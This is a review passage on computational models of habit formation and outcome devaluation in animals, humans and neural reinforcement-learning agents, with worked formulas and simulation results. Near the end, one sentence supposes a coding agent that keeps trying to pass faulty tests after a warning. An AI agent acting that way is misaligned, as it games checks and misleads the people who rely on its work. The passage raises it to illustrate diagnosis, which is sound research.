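Take the same two actions, with means of 1.0 and 0.2, and suppose both distributions have the same standard deviation s. The general formula for normal distributions that Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, provide then reduces to

VPI = s × [φ(d) − d × Φ(−d)], where d = (m₁ − m₂)/s

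Here φ(d) is the height of the standard normal curve at d, and Φ(−d) is the probability of a value below −d. Early in training, let s be 0.5. Then d is 1.6, φ(d) is 0.1109 and Φ(−d) is 0.0548, so

VPI = 0.5 × (0.1109 − 1.6 × 0.0548) ≈ 0.012

If the agent earns an average of 0.05 units of reward per second and planning takes a tenth of a second, it forgoes 0.005 units of reward by planning. The value of perfect information for either action is greater than this, so the agent should plan.

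Later in training, let s be 0.1. The two means are eight standard deviations apart, so there is almost no chance that the agent has ranked the actions wrongly. The value of perfect information is practically zero, so the agent should stop planning. It would have stopped much earlier, when s fell to about 0.43.

If the two means are equal, d is zero and the formula becomes s × 0.399. With s at 0.1, the value of perfect information is about 0.040, which is eight times the cost, so the agent should keep planning even though its estimates are as precise as before.

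| Means of the two actions | Standard deviation | Value of perfect information | Plan at a cost of 0.005? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.012 | Yes |
| 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.1 | Practically zero | No |
| Equal | 0.1 | 0.040 | Yes |

Even when actions have equal means, an agent with the same planning cost would stop planning and choose by habit once its uncertainty, s, fell below about 0.013. The agent that Keramati and colleagues simulated never becomes that certain, because its habit system gradually forgets old experience.

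### Simulated training and devaluation

Keramati and colleagues tested the rule in a simple version of the lever task. The simulated rat earned a reward of 1 by pressing the lever and then entering the food tray, and nothing if it did these in the wrong order. It trained for either 40 or 240 rewarded trials. The researchers then changed the food's value from 1 to −1 in the planning system, left the habit system unchanged, and tested the agent without food. They averaged the results over 3,000 runs.

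After 40 trials, planning was still worth the time it took. When the food lost its value, the probability of pressing fell immediately to 50%, the same as the probability of going straight to the tray. After 240 trials, devaluation had no immediate effect. The agent had stopped planning by then, as its deliberation time had reached zero after about 100 trials.

The change in behaviour after 40 trials was clear but small. Even before devaluation, the simulated rats chose the lever at most about 60% of the time, because their choices were quite random. A drop from 60% to 50% gives a devaluation index of only 0.09. The drop would be larger if the choices were less random. An experimenter with only a few agents like these could easily miss the effect.

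The agents trained for 240 trials were insensitive to devaluation only early in the test. Without food, their average reward gradually fell towards zero, and so did the reward they gave up by taking time to plan. At the simulation's update rate, about 34 unrewarded updates would halve the average. The habit system also learned that pressing was no longer rewarded, which brought the stored values of the two actions closer together and made planning more useful. The agents eventually resumed planning and adjusted to the devaluation. Dezfouli and colleagues saw a similar delay in rats, although that result has other possible explanations.

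This delayed recovery requires the agent to keep learning during the test. If an experimenter freezes the agent's stored values and its estimate of the average reward, neither side of the planning rule will change. The same overtrained agent could therefore look permanently habitual in a frozen test but only temporarily habitual if it could keep learning.

In another simulation, the agent could press either of two levers, which earned different but equally valuable foods. Even after 240 trials, the value distributions for the two levers overlapped heavily, so planning remained worthwhile. When one food lost its value, the agent quickly switched to the other lever. The rule can therefore explain why some rats that choose between two foods remain sensitive to devaluation after long training. It may also explain why the overtrained mice in Bar Or and Klavir's experiment did not remain sensitive.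 The tone on each trial indicated which lever would be rewarded, so the values of the two presses were far apart.

The theories make different predictions when two available actions have clearly different values. Keramati and colleagues predict that the agent will eventually choose by habit, because it no longer needs exact values to pick the better action. The theory of Daw and colleagues does not take the gap between the values into account, and it predicts that planning will continue in a task with two actions and two outcomes. Keramati and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this. Such an experiment would be fairly easy with artificial agents, since a researcher can change the size of one reward and keep everything else the same.

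The speed-accuracy rule also predicts how long choices take. Keramati and colleagues applied it to an experiment in which people learned by trial and error whether to touch a screen after each of two signals. The correct responses later reversed without warning. People were slower to start responding while working out the correct responses than when applying them. The simulated agent showed the same pattern because it planned more while its stored values were unreliable. People's movement speed stayed constant, which makes general hesitation a less likely explanation. The rule was less accurate about the effect of extra options. It predicted that deliberation time would rise in proportion to the number of options, but in people it rises with the logarithm of that number.

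According to ModelDB's *Speed/accuracy trade-off between the habitual and the goal-directed processes*, Viejo, Girard and Khamassi later rebuilt the model and reproduced the simulation with one lever. Their replication shows that the result does not depend on a mistake in the original code, but it provides no new evidence that animals follow the rule.

Pezzulo and colleagues obtained a similar decline in planning with a simpler rule. Their simulated rat divided its uncertainty about an action by the gap between the values of the two available actions, and planned only if the result exceeded a threshold. In a maze with a steady reward at one end, the rat simulated fewer and shorter paths as it gained experience. In the model of Keramati and colleagues, a fall in the average reward lowers the threshold for planning, but here the threshold was fixed. The decline in planning therefore doesn't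 depend on the exact formula for the threshold, but the return of planning during extinction may.

### If planning is imperfect

The speed-accuracy rule treats the result of planning as the exact value of an action. Keramati and colleagues consider this reasonable for devaluation experiments, where animals usually have a chance to learn the outcome's new value before the test. They acknowledge that the assumption fails at the very start of training, when the planner has no more information than the habit system, so the agent spends time planning without learning anything useful.

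This assumption changes the result of the worked example. Suppose the planner's own estimates have an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, as large as the habit system's uncertainty early in training. A rational agent would combine the two estimates instead of replacing one with the other. The information from planning would then be worth about 0.0014, which is less than the planning cost of 0.005. Under the original rule, the agent would still value the information at 0.012 and choose to plan.

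An artificial agent's planner may have to learn how the environment works, and it may make smaller errors as training continues. Planning could then be too inaccurate to be worthwhile at first, become worthwhile as the planner improves, and stop being worthwhile once the habit system is reliable. Sensitivity to devaluation would rise before it fell, as it did in Iguchi and colleagues' rats.

The simulated planner relied partly on the habit system. It looked at most three steps ahead and used the habit system's values for everything beyond that. Because the lever task repeated itself, those values still reflected the food's original worth after devaluation. This did not prevent a clear response to devaluation after 40 trials.

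Sezener and colleagues, including two of the three researchers who developed the original model, later called its assumption of unlimited planning very strong and removed it. Their agent decides one step at a time whether to look further ahead, and uses stored values for everything beyond the point where it stops. Looking one step further replaces only a small part of the uncertain stored value, removing about 10% of the variance at the discount factor of 0.95 used in their simulations.

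Without the assumption, looking one step ahead in the worked example is worth almost nothing when the means are 1.0 and 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The standard deviation would have to be about 1.4 for a single step to be worth 0.005. A single step takes less time than a full plan, so a smaller benefit should justify it, but the benefit in this case is still too small. When the means are equal and the standard deviation is 0.1, one step is worth about 0.012, and planning can continue. Dropping the assumption therefore does not change the prediction about equal actions, but it moves the switch to habit earlier in training.

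The switch is also gradual in this later model, because the agent looks fewer steps ahead as its stored values become more reliable. Devaluing an outcome three steps away will affect its choice while it plans four steps ahead, but not once it plans only two. Extended training would thus remove sensitivity to distant outcomes before nearby ones. A test that devalues an outcome one step away could show normal sensitivity in an agent already insensitive to more distant outcomes.

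People seem to plan less far ahead when time is short. In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) gave 30 people a three-stage task in which the reward moved between four possible end points. Half had two seconds for each response and half had 700 milliseconds. Both groups mixed full planning with a strategy of looking one step ahead and then using stored values, but the group with less time relied more on the one-step strategy. This supports the idea that people trade accuracy for speed. The experiment did not compare short with long training, so it does not show that practice reduces planning in the same way.

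### What an artificial agent must have

The speed-accuracy model's prediction applies only to an agent with two controllers. The fast controller must be able to perform the task on its own after enough training, and the slow one must be able to use information that an outcome has lost its value. If a network that cannot deliberate became less sensitive to devaluation with training, the model would not explain why.

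Deliberation must also have a disadvantage that affects the agent's choices. The value of perfect information in the formula can become tiny, but it never reaches zero for normal distributions with any remaining uncertainty. An agent that loses nothing by deliberating should therefore always do so. A program that runs the same search before every move, whatever the search is worth, cannot save time by relying on habit. The developer's electricity bill counts as a disadvantage only if the agent's training or its arbitration rule takes it into account. A reward that shrinks with every second of delay, or a penalty for each step of reasoning, would affect the agent's choices in the required way.

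The theory predicts that extended training will make an agent insensitive to devaluation only if the task is stable and the available actions clearly differ in value. If rewards keep changing, the habit system's stored values remain uncertain and planning remains useful. An agent trained for a very long time on two equally good options could also remain fully sensitive to devaluation without contradicting the theory. An experiment designed to find insensitivity after overtraining should therefore use a stable task with one clearly better action, and include a task with equal options as a comparison.

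How an agent learns that an outcome has been devalued could matter even more if the agent reads instructions. Keramati and colleagues assume that a verbal message changes what the planner knows without affecting the decision whether to plan. An overtrained agent would then ignore a message that the outcome is worthless. The researchers recognise that people can sometimes use such a message to override a habit, which their model does not explain. In a language model, the same input text can influence both a quick answer and a longer chain of reasoning, so the message may change the quick answer directly or prompt longer reasoning. In either case, insensitivity may not appear even when the other conditions hold.

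A researcher can check this explanation separately from the devaluation test by recording how much an agent deliberates as training lengthens. Deliberation should decline before or together with sensitivity to devaluation, and forcing the overtrained agent to plan should restore its sensitivity. If sensitivity falls while deliberation stays the same, or does not return when the agent is forced to plan, the cause must be something other than a decision to save time.

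## Theories without a switch from planning to habit

In the speed-accuracy model of Keramati and colleagues, an overtrained agent ignores a devaluation because it has stopped planning. Other theories predict the same behaviour in agents that plan before every choice, or in agents whose habits don't store information about reward. These theories matter for artificial agents because a network may have no separate planner that training could switch off.

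### Repetition without reward

Thorndike, who held that reward strengthens responses, also proposed a "law of exercise". As *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* explains, this law holds that people tend to repeat past actions whether or not they were rewarding. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig built a model of habit on this idea in *Habits without Values* (2019). Each action has a habit strength, H, that depends only on how often the agent has performed it. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, use the same rule:

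new H = old H + α × (a − old H)

Here a is 1 for the action the agent has just performed and 0 for the alternatives, and α sets the speed of learning. The rule looks like the model-free update for stored values, except that a record of the agent's action replaces the reward, so a press that earns nothing strengthens the habit as much as one that earns a pellet.

If the agent performs the same action every time and the learning rate α is 0.04, habit strength H reaches 0.80 after 40 repetitions and more than 0.999 after 240. If α is 0.001, H is only 0.21 after 240 repetitions and needs about 6,000 to come close to 1. The rule therefore predicts that habits grow with practice, but how many trials this takes depends on the α that the modeller chooses. An agent that divides its choices evenly between two levers will have a habit strength of about 0.5 for each, however long it trains.

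Devaluing the food has no effect on H. Unrewarded pressing during an extinction test increases H, whereas a model-free learner would lower its stored value for pressing. In The Brown Daily Herald's *study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019), Shenhav said that if habits are value-free, changing the value of an outcome is not enough, and the behaviour itself has to be relearned. In a separate chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue that this view conflicts with the common practice of equating habits with model-free reinforcement learning.

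In experiments by Dickinson and colleagues, the rats that ignored devaluation were those trained on an interval schedule, not a ratio schedule. Repetition alone predicts the opposite, because rats have more reason to press quickly on a ratio schedule and so should form stronger habits there. The 2019 model accounts for the result with a second component, an arbitrator that sets how much the habit system and the goal-directed system each contribute. The goal-directed system has more influence when the available actions differ clearly in what they produce, and the habit system has more when one action has become much stronger than the rest. On an interval schedule, pressing faster barely increases reward, so the goal-directed system favors pressing less strongly and habit can take over sooner.

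Bouton's experiments with tones are also hard to explain by repetition alone. The rats that earned a pellet during only half the tones needed more tones to reach the same number of rewarded presses, so they presumably pressed at least as often as the others. Yet only these rats stayed sensitive to devaluation.

There is good evidence that repetition has some effect of its own. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a sound was mostly high or low. Dopamine release in the tail of the striatum followed the mice's movements and did not respond to reward. It shrank as the mice learned which way they would go after each sound, and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. The bracketed term in the update rule should behave the same way,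 since it measures how unexpected an action was. Artificially triggering dopamine release there made the mice more likely to repeat the action they had just paired with the sound. This signal could consolidate choices that another system had already found, but it could not teach the mice which action earned a reward.

People show a similar bias. According to *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, people were more likely to make choices they had made often before, regardless of reward, although reward had a larger effect. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, had 60 people practise a repeating sequence of 12 key presses, with 600 milliseconds to make each press. Occasionally two targets appeared, one with an 80% chance of reward and the other with a 20% chance. People chose the better target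 more often when it came next in the practised sequence, and less often when the worse target came next. Models in which the habit grew with each repetition explained these choices better than models based on reward alone. None of these studies devalued an outcome, so they support the mechanism but don't show that it causes insensitivity to devaluation.

### A simple policy that copies practised behaviour

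Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, obtained a related effect in a neural network agent without an arbitrator. The agent has two recurrent networks, which are networks that carry information from one step to the next. One produces the policy that controls behaviour, π, and the other produces a simpler default policy, π₀. Training maximises

expected reward − λ × [complexity of π₀ + divergence of π from π₀]

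where λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent gains by making the default as simple as possible and by departing from it only when the extra reward justifies the cost. The default therefore comes to contain the agent's most frequent behaviour. In a navigation task with one common destination and one rare one, the intact agent could reach either on request. When the researchers removed the main network, the agent ignored the request and went to the common destination.

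The next test was contingency degradation, in which pressing a lever no longer affects whether a reward arrives. The longer the agent had trained, the longer it kept pressing. After short training, the main network could change its behaviour freely. After long training, the default network had also come to favour pressing, and the main network was penalised for doing anything else. Removing the default network weakened the effect of training length.

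This is direct evidence that a neural agent can become less flexible with practice and that one part of it is largely responsible. But the agent experienced the new contingency as it acted, so the result shows how quickly it relearned. For a devaluation test, the formula suggests that an overtrained agent should still stop if the outcome is bad enough, because the penalty is traded off against reward.

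### A planner that treats the devaluation as a separate situation

Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, simulated an agent that has no habits and chooses every action by working out the consequences. Because actions can have different consequences in different situations, the agent groups its experiences into inferred situations, called latent causes, and learns a separate model of the world for each. At each choice, it uses what it can observe to infer which model applies.

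The simulated planning agents reproduced the classic overtraining effect. They pressed a lever for pellets in either 30 or 60 training trials. The lever then disappeared, and for 15 trials eating a pellet made agents in the devaluation group ill. Control agents also became ill, but not from eating pellets. After 30 training trials, the devaluation group pressed less than the controls. After 60, the two groups did not differ reliably, and the interaction between training length and devaluation was significant.

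This happened because longer training made the illness more surprising. The agent starts out as if it had already seen eating lead once to each of six possible states. After 30 good pellets, its model of the task gives illness a probability of 1 in 36, and after 60, a probability of 1 in 66. A new model with no history would give illness a probability of 1 in 6. The first illness fits a new situation 6 times better than the old one after short training, and 11 times better after long training. The agent also starts with a strong bias against inventing new situations, which more evidence can overcome.

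After short training, the agent usually attributed the illness to the situation it already knew and revised its belief that pellets were pleasant. After long training, it attributed more of the illness to a new situation and left the original belief intact. When the lever came back, the agent inferred that it was in the original situation and planned correctly, but with a model in which pressing still led to a pleasant pellet.

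The same agents refused the pellets in a consumption test, where food was available without the lever. This test looked more like the illness trials, so the agents applied what they had learned in those trials. Garrett and colleagues thus show that an animal that refuses the food but still presses for it isn't necessarily acting from habit. Experimenters usually run a consumption test to check that a devaluation has worked, and many would take this combination of results as proof of habit. The agents also became insensitive after only 30 training trials if the illness occurred in a different box, as rats had in an experiment by Bouton and colleagues.

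The theory explains other versions of the test less well. If an animal has eaten its fill, its fullness during the test is a cue that should discourage pressing. Garrett and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which limits how far they can explain results such as those of Iguchi and colleagues, who devalued food this way. Contingency degradation is also hard to explain with this theory. If an agent infers that it has entered a new situation, it has no reason to expect pressing to work there, so it should press less.

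Whether an artificial agent becomes insensitive to devaluation could depend on how the outcome is devalued. The simulated agent learned a separate model of consequences for each situation but used the same reward values in all of them, so it could learn that pellets cause illness in one situation without applying this to the others. If an experimenter had directly lowered the value of the pleasant state that eating leads to, the new value would have applied in every situation, and the agent should have stopped pressing no matter how long it had trained.

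### Planning a fixed distance ahead

Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, combine planning and stored values in a single calculation. Their agent looks the same distance ahead before every action:

value of an action = discounted reward over three steps + 0.73 × stored value of the state that follows

The three steps are enough to go to the lever, go to the food tray and eat. The factor of 0.73 comes from discounting later rewards by 10% per step. The model has no mechanism for switching planning on or off, and the search never becomes shorter.

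The researchers trained the agent for between 1 and 40 sessions of 30 minutes, with ten runs for each number of sessions. The lever delivered pellets on an interval schedule averaging 30 seconds. They then changed the value of eating the pellet from 1 to −1 and gave the agent a five-minute test without food. Devaluation had less effect on pressing as the number of training sessions increased.

Okitsu and Sakai attribute this to the two parts of the calculation developing at different speeds. The agent learns fairly quickly what each action leads to, so planning dominates at first. The stored values take longer to develop because they have to predict rewards further into the future. As they develop, they contribute more to each choice, and they still reflect what the pellets were worth before devaluation. Sensitivity should therefore decline gradually until the stored values stop changing.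 The researchers chose learning rates that let behaviour settle within the planned sessions, so the model doesn't predict how many sessions a real animal would need.

They also ran the test with all learning frozen after training. In the ordinary version, they compared pressing at the end of training with pressing during the test. This difference combines the agent's immediate response to the pellet's new value with whatever it learns once pressing stops producing food. In the frozen version, they tested the agent with and without the devaluation, so any difference must come from applying the new value to what the agent already knew. Sensitivity again declined with training, so the decline was not due only to slower relearning in long-trained agents.

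Freezing does not show which part of the agent's knowledge caused the decline in sensitivity. Okitsu and Sakai found that the stored values changed over the 40 sessions, which fits their explanation, but they do not report removing or resetting those values to see whether it returned.

### A head start for the practised action

Zhang and colleagues model a choice as a race between actions. The agent repeatedly evaluates each action's expected outcome, adds that value to a running preference for the action, and chooses the first action whose preference reaches a threshold. Habit strength sets where each preference starts, and the agent's goals determine how quickly it rises. A well-practised action starts so close to the threshold that the agent's goals have little time to affect the choice.

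In their simulation, the habit strength of pressing rose from just below 0.75 after 40 trials to almost 1, the level of the threshold, after 240. Devaluation reduced pressing sharply after short training but much less after long training. Agents trained with two levers remained sensitive, since neither habit rose much above 0.5. The result also depended on the assumption that the agent occasionally considers goals that neither action can satisfy. This provided the small push that a practised press still needed to reach the threshold when the food was devalued.

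The model makes the unusual prediction that habitual responses should become slower after devaluation, because the food no longer helps them reach the threshold. Wagner and colleagues used their key-pressing task to test the idea of a head start, with mixed results. When the practised key was also the better choice, people seemed to start closer to choosing it. When it was the worse choice, their starting point did not shift reliably, and the habit slowed the build-up of evidence for the better key.

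### What should restore sensitivity

The theories differ in what should make an overtrained agent respond to devaluation again.

| Why the agent is insensitive | More deliberation | Removing the effect of repetition | A cue that the devaluation applies here |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has stopped planning to save time | Should help | Should help only if it makes the agent plan | Should not help unless it prompts planning |
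| Repetition has strengthened the action | Should not help | Should help | Should not help |
| A default policy has copied the action | Should not help | Should help, at least partly | Should not help |
| It treats the devaluation as a separate situation | Should not help | Nothing to remove | Should help |
| Stored values outweigh a short search | Should help if the search goes further | Should not help, but resetting stored values should | Should not help |
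| The practised action has a head start | Should help if the agent must gather more evidence | Should help | Should not help |

Time to deliberate is the easiest of these factors to vary in people. Hardwick and colleagues' results favour the theories in which deliberation helps, although their experiment did not devalue an outcome.

The rat experiments do not point to a single explanation. Steinfeld and Bouton's rats ignored the devaluation only in the box where they had trained extensively. A planner with separate models could behave the same way, because the illness would be less surprising in the less familiar box. A habit tied to one box would also produce this result. None of these theories easily explains why an unexpected meal restored sensitivity in another of Bouton's experiments. The meal gave the rats no information about whether the devaluation applied to the lever, and it did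 not undo their many repetitions.

Researchers therefore cannot infer the cause of insensitivity after long training from behaviour alone, even when an experiment has shown that the insensitivity increases with training. Schulz and Scheuber similarly argue that devaluation tasks are simple enough for an agent built on a language model to solve in many ways, so researchers need to intervene inside the agent as well as observe its behaviour. The cause also affects what a developer should do. If a coding agent keeps trying to pass faulty tests because it thinks the warning about them concerned another project, a clearer warning should be enough. If repetition has strengthened the behaviour itself, the agent may need retraining even if it understands the warning.

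## Neural agents devalued after short and long training

Two research teams have trained neural network agents for different lengths of time and then removed a reward, one from a maze exit and the other from a lever. In both studies, agents that had trained for longer changed their behaviour less, or took longer to change it. But both teams had built their agents with a part meant to act as a habit, so some of the effect may follow directly from the design.

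### A simulated robot in a T-shaped maze

Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, simulated a robot that starts each trial at the foot of a T-shaped maze. Its camera covers all directions at a resolution of 16 by 64 pixels, and at every step the robot chooses how far to move and in which direction. A trial ends when the robot reaches an exit or after 60 steps. At first, the left exit gives a reward of 1,000 and the right exit gives 500. Hitting a wall incurs a penalty of 1. The robot discounts future rewards by 10% per step, so it benefits from leaving quickly.

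Four numbers, which the researchers call the agent's intention, represent what it is about to do, and a single network turns them into movement. The agent computes its intention in two ways. The habitual intention comes directly from what the camera has shown during the trial. The goal-directed intention comes from a search that uses a picture of the place the agent should reach. In each round, the agent tries 256 possible intentions, predicts what it would see after each, and bases the next round on the 32 whose predictions best match the picture. The search lasts at most 16 rounds.

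Both intentions are normal distributions. The agent averages the two, giving each a weight of one divided by its variance:

combined intention = (habitual / habitual variance + goal-directed / goal-directed variance) / (1 / habitual variance + 1 / goal-directed variance)

Suppose one of the four numbers steers the robot, with −1 meaning left and +1 meaning right. The habit's output is −1, and the search's is +1, which is correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the habit's standard deviation is 0.2, the weights are 25 for the habit and 100 for the search, so the average is 0.6 and the robot turns right. If practice has reduced the habit's standard deviation to 0.05, its weight is 400, so the average is −0.6 and the robot turns left, even though the search's output is the same.

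The agents first took 100,000 random steps, storing the experience without learning from it. They then trained for 40,000, 80,000, 160,000 or 320,000 steps with a picture of the left exit as their goal. To devalue that exit, the researchers cut its reward to zero, updated the reward stored for it in the agents' memory, and replaced the goal picture with one of the right exit. They compare this to making an animal's food nauseating or letting the animal overeat.

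### The first two trials after devaluation

Han and colleagues trained 50 agents for each duration, each from a different random seed. They counted how often the agents reached each exit in the last two trials before devaluation and the first two after it, giving 100 trials in each period. Agents trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps switched significantly towards the right exit. The switch was weaker after 160,000 or 320,000 steps. A chi-squared test on the change in right-exit choices supported this decline, although the researchers show the counts only as bar charts. Some agents set off towards the left exit and then turned back to the right.

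The habit also had more weight in the longer-trained agents during these two trials, mainly because it had become more precise. This pattern matches the worked example and is consistent with the agents' behaviour.

This decline in sensitivity makes the experiment the closest neural-agent equivalent of Adams's experiment with rats. The statistical evidence is somewhat weaker than 100 independent trials per group would provide, because each agent contributed two trials and an agent that went left once was probably more likely to go left again.

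The agents also kept learning during the test, and the right exit still gave a reward of 500, so this was not an extinction test. But they had little time to relearn, since they updated their networks every five steps. That allows at most 24 updates in two trials, compared with 8,000 in the shortest training period. Each update could replay many old trips to the left exit with the remembered reward changed to zero, so a stricter test would freeze the networks. Even so, relearning is unlikely to explain most of the immediate switch in the briefly trained agents.

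### How much the maze agent's design explains

The researchers gave the maze agents a picture of the new destination, whereas a rat in a devaluation test has to infer from the outcome's lost value that it should act differently. The experiment shows that heavily trained agents were less likely to act on a new goal, but not whether they could have worked out from the lost reward that they needed one.

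Under the averaging rule, the habit will outweigh the search if it becomes certain enough, but the rule does not guarantee that the habit will become more certain than the search as training continues. That part of the result emerged from learning. In an earlier version of the agent, described in Han, Li and colleagues (2023), *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, the habitual intention had a fixed standard deviation of 1, so practice could not make it more certain. In the 2024 version, a network sets the standard deviation and training can shrink it. However, the researchers also steadily lowered the target for randomness in the agents' movements during training, so some of the growing certainty may have come from this schedule rather than from practice.

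A precise habit also affects the search before the agent averages the two intentions. The search pays a penalty for moving away from the habit, which for each of the four numbers includes the term

0.1 × (goal-directed mean − habitual mean)² / (2 × habitual variance)

In the worked example, the two means are 2 apart. This term is 5 when the habit's standard deviation is 0.2, and 80 when it is 0.05. The penalty for the same change of plan is therefore 16 times as large after the habit has become more precise, which pushes the search towards the old answer.

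The agent can also end its search too early. To save computation, it stops as soon as the average standard deviation of the combined intention falls to 0.05. If the habit alone is that precise, the agent stops after one round, whether or not the habit leads to the current goal. The model of Keramati and colleagues has a similar rule for when to stop planning, but the maze agent's rule depends only on its certainty, not on how much reward it could gain by searching further.

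All three effects depend on the habit's variance. A researcher could test this explanation by widening an overtrained agent's habitual distribution by hand and repeating the devaluation. If the agent then went right, the knowledge needed to reach the right exit must have survived the training.

The agent may have lost that knowledge. Its memory holds 8,192 trials, and new trials replace the oldest ones. An agent that averaged fewer than 39 steps per trial over 320,000 steps would have overwritten all of its random exploration. If it had gone left on nearly all of its later trials, it would have had few memories of the right-hand side to keep its predictions accurate. The search could then fail even without interference from the habit. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may be unable to plan routes to places that its habitual behaviour does not cover.

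The researchers also tested the search on its own in another experiment with a different training history. Both exits gave the same reward, and the goal picture showed each equally often. After freezing the networks, the researchers gave 12 agents new goals, such as reaching a particular spot or seeing as much red as possible, and had them act only on the goal-directed intention. The agents succeeded in most trials. This shows that the search can work well in an agent that has kept visiting both sides of the maze, but not whether it still works after 320,000 steps of going left.

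### Slower relearning after longer training

In a further experiment, Han and colleagues let the agents continue learning after the left exit stopped giving reward. They compared agents with 80,000, 160,000 and 320,000 steps of earlier training, again with 50 seeds each. Agents with more earlier training needed more steps to reach 80% of the best possible performance.

The measurements suggest that a stronger habit does not explain how the longer-trained agents behaved. During relearning, their habitual intention became more uncertain than that of the other agents. At its lowest point, their habit's weight was also smaller than the others', which means that they were relying more on the goal-directed intention.

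The goal-directed part was itself slow to adapt. The researchers tracked a training loss that combines the errors in the agent's predictions with the gap between its two intentions. Over the first 100,000 steps after the change, this loss was higher in agents that had trained longer beforehand. Han and colleagues suggest that the penalty for differing from the habit may have slowed the goal-directed part's adaptation. A general decline in the ability to learn could also have contributed.

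Longer training therefore seems to have caused two different problems in the same agent. In the first two trials, a precise habit had too much influence. Over the following thousands of steps, the habit lost influence, but the part that should have replaced it learned slowly. So a slow recovery after a change in reward is weak evidence that an agent was insensitive to devaluation at the start.

### A lever that stops paying

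The two-network agent of Moskovitz and colleagues provides the other direct evidence on training length. Its training objective favours behaviour that can be reproduced from a short description, so it penalises both a complex default policy and departures from that default.

In the overtraining simulation, the agent chose on each trial between pressing a lever and "leisure". Pressing earned a reward of 1 on half of the trials, and leisure always earned 0.1. The researchers trained agents for between 100 and 2,000 trials, in steps of 100. They then changed the rewards, trained the agents for another 750 trials, and measured how likely the agents still were to press. Agents with longer initial training were more likely to press.

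Moskovitz and colleagues call this change contingency degradation, but according to their Methods, the lever simply stopped producing reward, while leisure still earned 0.1. In another version, leisure also earned an extra reward of 1 on half of the trials, so pressing meant missing out on it. In both versions, the agent could press, receive nothing and learn from this hundreds of times, so the result is weak evidence about sensitivity to devaluation.

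Much of the persistence also follows from the objective. The penalty has a weight of 0.1 in this simulation. For a single choice, the best policy under such a penalty starts from the default's odds of choosing leisure over the lever and multiplies them by

e^(d / 0.1)

where d is the difference in average reward between leisure and pressing. When the lever stops paying, d is 0.1, and the odds of leisure rise by a factor of only 2.7. In the version with the extra reward, d is 0.6, and they rise by a factor of about 403.

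| Chance of pressing under the default policy | Best chance of pressing when the lever stops paying | Best chance when leisure also earns the extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 97% | 20% |

An agent whose default strongly favours the lever should therefore keep pressing almost every time, even if it correctly predicts that pressing yields no reward. The 0.1 it would gain from leisure is too small to outweigh the penalty for departing from its default. If pressing instead produced an unpleasant outcome worth −1, the agent with a 99% default should press only about 0.2% of the time.

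The same formula explains why the length of training matters. During initial training, pressing earns 0.4 more than leisure on average, so the best policy multiplies the default's odds of pressing by about 55. The default then copies this stronger preference, which allows the main network to move further in the same direction. After the change, each cycle divides the odds of pressing by only 2.7, so it takes about four cycles to undo one cycle of initial training. This calculation ignores the cost of complexity and the speed of learning, which both limit the effect in the actual networks, but it suggests that the objective alone would produce more persistence after longer training.

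Removing the default network weakened the effect without abolishing it, so the main network probably contributed too. Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce some persistence because an agent rarely tries actions it rates as inferior. If p is the chance of pressing, the average update to a simple two-action policy is proportional to p × (1 − p). This product is about 0.20 when the agent presses 73% of the time but only 0.007 when it presses 99.3% of the time, so the agent that presses more often will at first unlearn the action about 30 times more slowly. Longer training tends to raise p, so even an agent without a default network could take longer to give up the lever.

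The default network can also help agents learn new goals. Moskovitz and colleagues trained agents to reach half of the locations in a four-room building, then gave them the other half as goals. Agents penalised for complexity found the shortest routes to the new goals sooner than agents that were not. Many reinforcement learning systems discourage departures from a reference policy, and in several of them the agent learns that policy from experience. The mechanism could therefore arise in agents that nobody designed as models of habit. If the reference policy is fixed, however, longer training cannot move it towards the practised action, so this mechanism would not make the action more persistent.

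Another simulation with the same kind of agent varied the amount of practice without changing any rewards, so no outcome lost its value. The researchers based it on an experiment in which people saw coloured shapes and named either the colour or a colour word assigned to the shape. They trained the agent to name colours for 30,000 trials, then to name shapes by their assigned words for 45,000. At first, a conflicting colour slowed shape naming more than a conflicting shape slowed colour naming, but by 44,000 trials this had reversed. The researchers measured response times without updating the networks, so the reversal reflects what the agent had already learned. Like the human experiments under time pressure, the simulation shows that a practised response can interfere with another one.

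### Agents without a separate habit component

Most deep reinforcement learning agents have neither a habitual intention nor a learned default policy. *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen et al., 2020) introduced a test, Local Change Adaptation, that gives some idea of how these agents respond when an outcome loses value. The agent can reach two places, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 2, and learns to head for the first from almost anywhere. The researchers then cut the first reward to 1, and the agent discovers this only while confined to a small area around that place. To pass, it must switch to the second place even when it starts far away, where it has had no practice since the change.

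This is similar to devaluing food away from the lever, although the agent still acts in the small area and learns there that the reward has fallen. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test and applied it to PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn a model of their surroundings from images and use it to choose actions. The agents had to move a jointed arm to one of two targets. Neither adapted properly after the better target lost most of its value, so learning a model was not enough to make them sensitive to the change.

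The cause was the large memory of past experience that both agents kept learning from. When the researchers left this memory in place, the agents continued to overestimate the devalued target because most of their data came from before the devaluation. When the researchers replaced it with 50 random episodes, the agents learned the target's new reward but forgot the rewards elsewhere.

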